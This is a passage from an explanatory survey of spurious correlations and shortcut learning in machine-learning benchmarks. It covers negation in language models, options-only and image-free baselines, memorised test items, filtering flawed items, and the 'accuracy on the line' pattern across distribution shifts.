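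Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that anyone should want to remove all the correlations. Readers fill gaps with what is usually true, for instance that a person who receives a gift is happy, and a system that had unlearned such defaults would understand less. They make an exception for social stereotypes. The danger is that a system relies on a default when the text gives too little information to answer. They gave a sentiment classifier a sentence in which a reviewer says that, to their "great surprise", a film was different from what they had expected. The sentence does not indicate whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. They therefore recommend letting systems abstain or ask for more information.

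### Necessary words and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain why one remedy cannot suit both "pizza" and "not". They use two quantities from the study of causation:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

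A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction label, because deleting it changes the label. But it is not sufficient, because adding "not" to a neutral hypothesis often leaves it neutral. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They concede that, on a strict reading, this makes practically every word spurious, as in Gardner and colleagues' account. But unlike Gardner and colleagues, they conclude that a good system should ignore the director's name and use "not" together with its context.

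The measure ignores some of a word's effects on the label. In the restaurant grammar, adding a negation to any positive review with "was" makes it negative, so "wasn't" has a probability of sufficiency of 1 for the negative label and a spuriousness of 0. Adding a negation to "was disappointing" makes that review positive, but the formula leaves out such cases because it considers only reviews that are not already negative.

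Joshi and colleagues' experiments on inference data support the distinction between the two kinds of feature. One feature they used was "!!", which they added to the end of the hypothesis and which has no bearing on the label. The other was high word overlap, where more than 80% of the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Overlap is usually necessary for entailment but not sufficient. For example, "the doctor paid the actor" and "the actor paid the doctor" share every word, but neither entails the other.

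They balanced the labels for each feature, trained a network only on examples with the feature or only on examples without it, and tested it on both. For "!!", accuracy was similar in the two groups. For overlap, a network trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, although overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. The two groups require different knowledge. For example, a high-overlap pair may require knowing whether "whole" and "entire" mean the same, and a low-overlap pair may require knowing whether northern Canada is cold. When they instead erased each feature from a network's internal representation, accuracy fell slightly for "!!" and a lot for overlap.

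Measuring how much a system relies on a necessary feature is also hard, because any test has to change the words around it. The same network scored 56.2% on high-overlap, non-entailed pairs from a specially constructed test, and 93.6% on such pairs from ordinary MultiNLI data. The constructed pairs used grammar that was rare in training, such as the passive voice, so unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap may explain part of the gap.

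### Larger models and the word "not"

Schwartz and Stanovsky hoped that large pretrained models, which can learn a task from a few examples, would avoid the quirks of large training sets, and Joshi and colleagues had a similar hope. The early results were mixed. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant phrases such as "and green is not red" to MultiNLI hypotheses without changing the correct label. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent.

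| Prompt | Ordinary pairs | With a negated phrase added |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 85.6 | 54.3 |
| With three examples | 83.9 | 49.7 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 81.3 | 58.3 |
| With both | 83.0 | 67.3 |

Examples helped only when they included reasoning. Negation probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Repeating phrases like "and red is red", which contain no negation, also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the question-only prompt, to 67.4%, so the odd wording seems to have contributed.

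In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mistake in six large open models, which gave "not" too little weight. When completing sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the models preferred the right answer to a wrong one for only 45% to 58% of negated sentences, compared with 92% to 97% of sentences without a negation. They typically failed by, for example, completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Inserting the negation nearly always moved the models' preferences in the right direction, but often not far enough. Some later steps of the models' computation promoted words associated with the unnegated phrase, and blocking those steps raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69% at the best setting. The researchers traced this tendency to pretraining on general text, so a benchmark's annotators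 cannot be its only source.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a similar weakness in commercial models. They inserted a negation into questions that a model had answered correctly and checked whether its answer changed. For example, a model might still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, and the range over eight models was 37% to 71%. They also measured confidence for the open models, which repeated an answer more often when their confidence in it had been higher.

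These failures fit Gardner and colleagues' worry that associations with single words can override the rest of the sentence, but here the misleading association is between two words, such as "fly" and "bird" or "Spain" and "Madrid". Training models to ignore "not" in response to the inference benchmarks would make this problem worse.

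## Is answering without the question or the image a shortcut?

Gururangan and colleagues' classifier did well on SNLI without seeing the premises. Researchers now run similar partial-input tests on large models. They withhold part of each item, usually the question of a multiple-choice item or the image of a visual one, and check whether the model still beats chance. If it does, it can get items right in a way the benchmark's makers did not intend. Whether the cue it used is spurious depends on both the definition of spurious and how the model succeeded.

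### Working out the chance level

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) adapted the test to large language models, using a prompt that lists the options, labelled A to D, but leaves out the question. Without it, a model that needs the question should do about as well as always choosing the most common letter in the answer key. For an image benchmark, researchers keep the prompt and remove the image. Some makers of new benchmarks now run both tests. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a set of Polish questions about images, includes one run without the image and one without the question.

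Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, but a model can beat that without reading anything if it favours a letter that is often correct. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran the options-only test on questions that a Ukrainian state commission had published for candidates for appeal-court judgeships. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 29.2%, but it answered A to 92% of the questions, and A was correct for 29% of all questions. To calculate the score expected from this letter preference alone, Ovcharov multiplied the share of the model's answers at each letter by the share of correct answers at that letter and added the four products. The result for Llama is 28.7%, only 0.5 points below its actual score.

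A second check moves the correct option to A, B, C and D in turn. If a model's choice does not depend on the content of the options, its accuracy at each position is the rate at which it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favours the last position, and its accuracy ran from 12.2% with the correct option at A to 65.0% at D. However, its four accuracies added up to 142.7%, so its choices also depended on the content of the options. For GPT-5.6 they added up to 200.9%, an average of about 50%.

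### How much models get right

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models on six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. The table shows some of their results beside some of Ovcharov's, in percent. MicroVQA contains questions about microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM contains medical questions with images, and LEXam comes from Swiss university law exams.

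| Benchmark | Withheld | Model | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian judges' exam | question | GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 95.8 | 25 |
| Ukrainian judges' exam | question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 74.0 | 25 |
| LEXam | question | GPT-5.6 | 22.8 | 80.8 | 25 |
| MicroVQA | image | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 20 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | image | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 20 |

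Asadi and colleagues summarise their results by dividing a model's accuracy without the images by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, but this ratio includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy on MicroVQA, where random guessing would have kept a third. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from its accuracy with and without images lowers the 71% to 57%. On a yes/no benchmark such as VQA-RAD, also one of the six benchmarks, random guessing would keep at least half of any model's accuracy.

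Even so, the effect is large, and other researchers have found it too. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, reports that leading models often guess correctly on medical benchmarks with the images removed. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Every model beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason before answering raised accuracy significantly in 25 of 36 cases with the question, but in only 15 of 36 without it.

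On some benchmarks, models can answer few questions without the images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 9% this way.

The wording of the prompt also affects the result. GPT-5.1 usually did better when Asadi and colleagues asked the question as if an image were attached than when they told the model that there was no image and that it should guess. When the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing, models often described one anyway, which the researchers call a mirage. A benchmark maker who uses only the guessing prompt will probably miss some of the items that a model can answer without the image.

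### Giveaways in the options and answers

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied a question about the best way to demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle. The stove is as good an answer as the engine, so being the odd one out has no effect on which option is correct. This makes it a spurious feature on the causal definition. It is also spurious on the invariance definition if the stated set includes questions by more careful writers. On the target-distribution definition, it is useful for predicting the answers to more questions by the same writers, but spurious for an exam where the odd one out is usually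 wrong.

A giveaway can also be spread over a whole benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, have the answer "2". To measure how much a model could learn from such patterns, they split the test questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had been scored by a model that had not trained on it. The model's average score rose from 24.7 before training to 42.7 after.

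Asadi and colleagues did something similar with chest X-ray questions, but used a separate public training set. Their 3-billion-parameter model could not process images. On held-out test questions, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Most of its advantage probably came from patterns in how the questions and answers were put together, since a small text model is unlikely to surpass radiologists in knowledge of lungs.

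### World knowledge

Brown and colleagues also point out that someone asked for the height of a refrigerator in a picture can estimate it well without any giveaway, from knowing how tall refrigerators usually are. Such knowledge seems to explain much of how models succeed on MMMU without the images. GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of this college-level benchmark's multiple-choice questions that way, while training on the other test questions did not improve the text-only model's accuracy (34.2% before, 33.6% after).

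The word "refrigerator" is not spurious on the causal definition, because changing it to "mug" would change which object the question is about, and so the correct answer. Its relation to height is also fairly stable across ordinary kitchens, though not if the stated set of environments includes hotel minibars. The word is useful in most real settings too, because a system without information about refrigerators would make worse estimates from blurred or badly angled pictures. So the cue is not spurious in an ordinary kitchen under any of the three definitions. It is still a shortcut on a test of vision, because the model would have given much the same answer without the picture. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model used the picture.

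Knowledge can also rule out options. One of the Ukrainian questions is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one differs only in having "various" instead of "minor". Someone who knows the civil code can reject "various" without seeing the question. The wording is not spurious on the causal definition, because replacing "various" with "minor" would make that option correct. But how the wording relates to the answer depends on the type of question, since a false statement is the right answer to "which of these is not true?" Without the question, Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.0% on 36 items of that negative type and 41.6% on 161 others. The difference is in the expected direction, but 36 items are too few to be sure.

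This kind of success is less of a problem for a law exam than the refrigerator example is for a vision test, because a judge should be able to recognise real law. But recognising the law does not show that the model can apply it to the case in the question.

### Reconstructing the question

Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchMarker* that options-only accuracy exaggerates how many items are flawed, because a reader can sometimes infer the question from the options. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, for example, a reader may guess that the question is about recycling and choose the can. They had three models answer from the options alone and guess the question, and counted an item as having a shortcut only if the models answered correctly and the guessed question did not match the real one. This reduced the share of suspect items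 from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found a similar pattern in the reasoning that models wrote out before answering. When a model tried to guess the missing question on ARC, its guess matched the real question in 83% of cases where its answer was right and 9% where it was wrong. This is limited evidence that the guess led to the answer, because a model that had picked an answer for some other reason, and then made up a question to fit, would also produce a matching question more often when its answer was right. The researchers checked that the written reasoning was consistent with the answers and mentioned cues they had planted, but they treat it as only "soft evidence" of how models reach their answers.

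Under the causal definition, the wrong options are spurious as clues to the question. If a question asks which item can be recycled, the soda can is still the answer when a used tissue replaces motor oil as a wrong option. Under the invariance definition, the wrong options are spurious if the stated set includes questions that share the same options but have different answers. Under the target-distribution definition, they are not spurious in ordinary use, because users supply the question, so the system doesn't need to reconstruct it and loses no accuracy.

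### Remembering the item

The item and its answer may also have been in the model's training data. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues sampled TruthfulQA items and found 47% of them online. On MMLU, a benchmark of college-level questions, ten models averaged 85% on items that were online and 75% on items that were not, though questions popular enough to be online may also be easier.

Ovcharov tested whether memory explained the models' success on the judges' exam, which had been public since July 2024. He first hid a wrong option and asked the model to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wrong options, so a model cannot work out their exact wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact text in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the items. But neither model did better without the question on the items whose wrong options it could reproduce. Ovcharov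 also tested GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly end before the exam was published. It gained only 1.2 points from reading the options, but it is also a weaker model, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

The exact wording of an item is spurious on the causal definition, because a paraphrase has the same answer. The invariance definition is hard to apply, as it was with the hospital marks, because a new item has no remembered answer to compare. On the target-distribution definition, remembering answers helps with published items but not with new ones, and it is spurious if the target contains familiar items edited so that their answers change.

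| How the model succeeds | Causal | Invariance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giveaway in how people wrote the options | spurious | spurious across writers | spurious where the pattern is absent or reversed and the system still follows it |
| World knowledge | not spurious | not spurious across ordinary cases | not spurious in ordinary use |
| Question reconstructed from the wrong options | spurious | spurious if some questions share options | not spurious where users supply the question |
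| Memory of the item | spurious | hard to apply | spurious for edited items with new answers |

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some blind answers about images come straight from the text, while others go through a false image that the model constructs internally. This is a hypothesis, based on patterns in the internal activity of two open models. If it is right, it matters for repairing the models. Even then, it would not add a fifth way to succeed, because an imaginary X-ray contains no information about the patient beyond what the model got from the question or from its training.

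### Does the model do the same with the whole item?

A successful partial-input test shows that an item can be solved without the full input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) says this "shows that a cue exists, not that models use it". However, GPT-5.6 answered 95.8% of the Ukrainian items correctly with the question and 51.5% without it, so the question made the difference on at least 44% of them. On the others, the model may have used the question, the options or both.

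To learn whether a model uses the withheld part of the input, researchers have to change that part. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) took inference items that a model could label from the hypothesis alone and edited the context so that the correct label changed. A model trained on complete items was able to follow the new context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models still relied on the partial input, depending on the task and the data.

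Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 multiple-choice items in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different answers, so a model that ignores the question can only get 50%. Twelve open models ranked in nearly the same order on these items as on the original benchmark (rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means the same order). The researchers conclude that no model got its rank by reading the options alone. But a weakness that all twelve shared equally would not have changed the order, so the result is weaker evidence of how much each score was inflated.

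There is also evidence that models use the options when they have the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared models' scores on the same questions in multiple-choice and free-text form. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher on multiple choice than on free text. When they could reason only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to their free-text performance.

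The failure of a partial-input model also does not prove that the benchmark is sound. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with an artificial dataset in which one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together give away the label. Neither sentence alone helps predict the label, but a model given both can score 100% without understanding either.

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found a more natural case. Seven open models fell to near chance on three image benchmarks when the image was missing. The researchers also took pictures containing an object, used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated, and asked the models whether the original object was there. The right answer was always "no", but the six models in this test said "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. The models evidently used the image,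 but the surrounding scene was often enough for them to report an object that had been removed, such as a baseball glove.

### Removing or rewriting items

The most common remedy is to remove the items that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every item that any of three models had answered correctly this way. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 61.5% on the full set and 15.4% on the remaining questions.

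That fall overstates how poorly the model interprets images. The method keeps only items that every model answered incorrectly without the image, so three models guessing at random among five options would remove 49% of the items (1 − 0.8³). If the text still leads a model to the same wrong option when the image is present, its score can fall below the 20% expected from guessing, as GPT-5.1's did. Its 15.4% score is therefore some evidence that the text influences the model even when it has the image, but it is not an estimate of how well the model interprets images. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned sets only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

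Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench, targeting questions with predictable answers. For a model trained on similar questions, the score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it, so the gap grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. They also included a better control, removing the same number of questions at random. This left the gap at 12.4, so the increase came from which questions the rules removed.

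Ovcharov found that a filter built with one model may not work for a stronger one. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options of each Ukrainian question, eight times in different random orders, and removed the question if Haiku was right at least five times. Haiku's accuracy without the questions fell from 38.3% on the full set to 20.4% on the 8,128 questions that were left. But GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining questions right from the options alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%. MMMU-Pro seems to have the same problem. Its makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the remaining 1,730 without the images.

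Rewriting the options can still leave clues to the answer. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in 197 questions with true legal statements taken from the answers to other questions. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy without the question dropped from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its accuracy with the question dropped less, from 79.2% to 74.6%. But 16.8% is well below chance, so the options still contain a clue, which now favors wrong answers. A system could exploit it by avoiding the options that look right.

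Another rewrite of MMLU, MMLU-Pro, used language models to produce more wrong options. The average accuracy of ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues estimate that the share of items with a correct option marked wrong rose from 10% to 22%, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from bad questions. They also found that removing the items they had classed as shortcuts did not change the ranking of the ten models.

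Changing the format may work better than repairing items one by one. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gives a group of questions one shared pool of options. In this format, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 88.7% to 81.2%, though part of the drop may come from having more options to choose from. LEXam avoids the problem because its options are phrases like "i and iii", which mean nothing without the statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on them without the question. Where options have to make sense by themselves, Ovcharov recommends publishing each model's score without the question, corrected for its preference for certain answer letters, next to its ordinary score.

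## What evidence would show that a feature is spurious?

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question must be using some cue, but you can't tell from its score whether the cue is spurious. Each of the three definitions requires a different test, and each test misses some cases.

| Definition | Test | What the evaluator needs | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Change the feature, leave all else alone, and ask for the correct label again | A clean edit and a fresh label | Whether the feature helps anyone to predict |
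| Invariance | Compare the feature's relation to the label across environments | Labelled data from environments that differ in the right way | Changes that none of the environments contain |
| Target-distribution | Score systems with and without the feature on a sample of the intended use | Labelled cases from that use | Every other use, and the reason for the result |

### Editing the input

Suppose someone edits a photograph of a cow, replacing the grass with sand, and a program changes its answer from "cow" to "camel". The program evidently uses the background. Suppose its answer also changes when the editor restores the grass and replaces the cow with a camel. The program responds to both edits, but the correct answer changes only when the animal does, so the background is spurious on the causal definition and the animal is not.

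| After the edit | The model's answer changes | The model's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The correct label changes | The model uses a cause of the label | The model ignores a cause, as when it still answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
| The correct label stays the same | The model uses a feature that is spurious on the causal definition | The model ignores such a feature |

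Editing an input and watching the model's answer can show whether the model uses a cue, but not whether the cue is spurious. In the LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, the experimenter trains a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tests it on Spanish prose and English code. If the classifier groups Spanish prose with Spanish code, it has learned to classify by language. Language is spurious if the task was to detect code, but not if the task was to detect Spanish, in which case the spurious feature is whether the text is code.

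Researchers who edit inputs often don't ask annotators to label the edited versions. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a training method in which an image generator makes four versions of each photograph with new backgrounds, and each version keeps the original label. This is safe if the label is a bird's species. But if the label were "pet" or "wild animal", an annotator might well change it if the same cat appeared in a forest instead of a living room.

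The assumption is harder to make when the label is a preference. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) studies systems that learn from choices between pairs of answers, and uses ties, pairs in which neither answer is better, to make these systems rely less on spurious features. The researchers controlled the data, so they could measure this reliance directly. To measure it for natural preferences, they would need edits that don't change an answer's quality. To edit length, for example, someone would have to judge whether shortening an answer makes it worse, and would then already have decided whether length is spurious under the causal definition.

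An editor also has to know which feature to edit. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tried SpRAy, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in what a network relies on. When the researchers used SpRAy's findings to choose between repaired models on one dataset, the models' validation scores had no meaningful relation to their test scores. The choice had worked when they used the true labels for the known misleading feature. The researchers suspect that SpRAy had found a different spurious correlation from the one they had in mind, but could not confirm it.

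### Environments that are too alike

A feature can pass the invariance test just because the environments resemble one another. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a quantity γ to measure how differently the environments affect the spurious features. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to separate the stable features from the spurious ones. In one simplified setting, the data required grow in proportion to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data required.

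In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. By the usual formula, about 200 images from each are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 85% and 86%, it would take about 19,000 from each. A few varied environments can therefore be more informative than many similar ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues add that a large difference in one feature does not guarantee that the others vary at all. They also prove that the data can sometimes be enough to identify the stable feature even though no fast algorithm can find it. The proof relies on an unproved assumption about how hard certain search problems are.

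Salaudeen and Koyejo show that a single environment can matter a lot. They trained methods on some Colored MNIST environments and tested them on the others, including one where colour indicated the wrong label 90% of the time. When they added an environment where colour indicated the right label 70% of the time, the methods' worst accuracy across environments stayed far below the median. When they instead added one where colour indicated the wrong label 80% of the time, the gap became much smaller.

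Data from another institution do not always supply the variation needed to show that a feature is spurious. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes networks that picked up on arrows and text labels, and reports that such associations emerge even when researchers train and test on other datasets.

### Scoring with and without the feature

Testing a system on a sample of its intended use answers the question that users usually have, but only for that use. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) borrows two terms from medicine that help compare this test with a controlled edit. An experiment has internal validity if it isolates cause and effect, and external validity if its result carries over to the wider population. A well-controlled edit can have internal validity without external validity. A score on a sample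 of the intended use is direct evidence about the population of interest, but it does not isolate the feature's effect unless the evaluator also scores a system that cannot use the feature.

That comparison depends on how the systems learn. A post from the Stanford AI Lab explains that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy when a model has more features than training cases. Suppose an outcome equals 2a + 2b, and a feature s equals a + 2b but has no effect on the outcome. The training data contain a single case, with a = 1 and b = 0, so s is 1 and the outcome is 2. Many rules fit this case, and a learner that picks the smallest weights chooses a + s if it has s, and 2a if it does not.

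In a new case with a = 1 and b = 1, the outcome is 4. The rule with s predicts 4, and the rule without it predicts 2. If s had been a − 2b, the rule with s would have predicted 0. In both versions s has no effect on the outcome, but it carries information about b, which never varied in training. Using s happens to help in the first version and hurt in the second. A with-and-without comparison therefore evaluates a feature together with a training set and a learning method, and more data could reverse the result.

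### Accuracy on the line

Researchers have also tried to infer from the scores of many models whether spurious features are a common problem. The usual picture is that a model exploits a spurious feature to do well on familiar data and then pays for it elsewhere. If so, the best models in distribution should often be poor out of distribution. On most benchmarks the opposite is true, a pattern called accuracy on the line. A common definition requires some number a and a small tolerance ε such that, for every model,

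|Φ⁻¹(accuracy in distribution) − a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy out of distribution)| ≤ ε.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Models that do better in distribution do better out of distribution if a is positive, and worse if a is negative.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that domain generalization methods, which are designed to work in environments absent from training, did no better on image datasets than careful ordinary training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls this a persistent puzzle.

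*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a distinction between diversity shift, in which the test contains unfamiliar kinds of input, and correlation shift, in which the test alters or reverses a spurious correlation. A model trained on photographs and tested on sketches faces a diversity shift, so relying on a spurious feature may not lower its score.

Colored MNIST shows when the pattern appears. Suppose several models classify some share of the images by colour and the rest by shape. The table gives their accuracy in the two training environments combined and in three possible new environments.

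| Share of images for which the model follows colour | In distribution | New: colour agrees 80% | New: colour agrees 60% | New: colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half | 80% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 42.5% |
| All | 85% | 80% | 60% | 10% |

Accuracy in the two settings rises together ("accuracy on the line") if colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time in the new environment. Below 75%, accuracy in one setting rises as accuracy in the other falls. This threshold is also the break-even point of the target-distribution definition. Colour is spurious under the causal and invariance definitions in all three columns, including the one where accuracy on the line holds.

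The choice of models matters too. If a dozen models differ only in how well they recognise shape, the better ones will score higher in every column, and the comparison will give no evidence about colour. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed reversals because they compared too narrow a range of models.

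Their main example is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals used to detect tumours. They took ten networks and retrained the last layer of each many times, which gave 1,000 ordinary models and 24,000 more from a method that pushes models to rely on different features. When they looked at one network at a time, higher accuracy at familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy at a new one beyond a certain point. When they pooled the ten networks and kept only ordinary models trained for the same length of time, this trade-off was no longer visible. They found similar trade-offs on four of five other datasets.

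### Which benchmarks expose reliance on spurious features?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) call a test set misspecified if it is meant to measure robustness to spurious correlations but contains no shift that makes those correlations harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold.

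According to an earlier workshop paper from the same project, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the non-causal correlations reverse out of distribution or their signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise. The last column of the table above shows a reversal. The column with 60% agreement shows a weakened signal, because colour still indicates the right label more often than not but now predicts it less accurately than shape does.

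Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited the leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered image datasets from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed collection and from WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications. It also covered CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, where the team found that spurious correlations were a concern for language models too. Only a few datasets passed. Colored MNIST meets the condition by construction when the test environment reverses the correlation between colour and label. For future benchmarks, the team recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation.

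Stanford HAI goes further and says that benchmarks with accuracy on the line contain no spurious correlations that models should ignore. The 80% column is a counterexample under two of the three definitions. Accuracy on the line is evidence only that relying on such features did not greatly reduce the tested models' accuracy on that test.

If accuracy out of distribution falls as accuracy in distribution rises, that does not prove that a model relies on spurious features. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can be enough to cause this reversal. More data does not fix it and may make it worse. An evaluator who finds a reversal still has to identify the feature responsible.

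### Reversals inside a test set

A benchmark can also show accuracy on the line overall and reverse it for some of its cases. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such cases with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's accuracy in distribution.
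2. Record which images or texts in the out-of-distribution test set each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy is as negatively correlated as possible with accuracy in distribution.
4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The shares follow from the counts.

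| Dataset | Test cases | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four sources) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

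On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 over the selected ones. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest or pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lung. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The reversal persisted, though its strength changed, when the models used for the search had different architectures from those used for the check.

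In a news article by Jarvis, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, one of the researchers says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. That ranking applies to each subset as a whole, and the model may still be right for most of the patients in it.

Suppose that model A beats model B on a test of 1,000 images. Both are right on 700 and both wrong on 100. Only A is right on 150, and only B is right on 50. Removing 110 of the images that only A got right leaves 890, on which B leads by 750 to 740. B is now better on a subset containing 89% of the test images, although only 5% of the test images are ones that B got right and A got wrong. Images that all models get right or all get wrong enlarge a subset without affecting which model is ahead. Because OODSelect can leave out the images where better models do best,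 the size of a reversed subset is an upper limit on the number of cases that better models handle worse, and perhaps a very loose one.

The finding that some such cases exist, and that new models fail on them in the same way, is much more secure. Wrong labels could in principle produce it, since a good model will disagree with a wrong label more often than a bad model will. But vision-language models with no training on these tasks kept a positive correlation on the selected images, between 0.62 and 1.00, which would be surprising if the labels were mostly wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that these models may have seen the datasets before.

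They also answer the objection that a correlation which holds in aggregate is not spurious, replying that a widespread social bias may hold in both the training and test data, so average performance looks fine while some groups suffer. Under the target-distribution definition, both the objection and the reply can be right. A cue can improve predictions for the hospital's patients as a whole and worsen them for those with pleural conditions, and each group is a legitimate target. A subset that nobody can describe is a poorer target, because no one could tell in advance whether a new patient belongs to it. The researchers asked language and vision models to describe the selected photographs and got answers such as "frost" and "motion blur" for the camera traps, but the descriptions were not consistent or robust.

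### Benchmarks that rank methods differently

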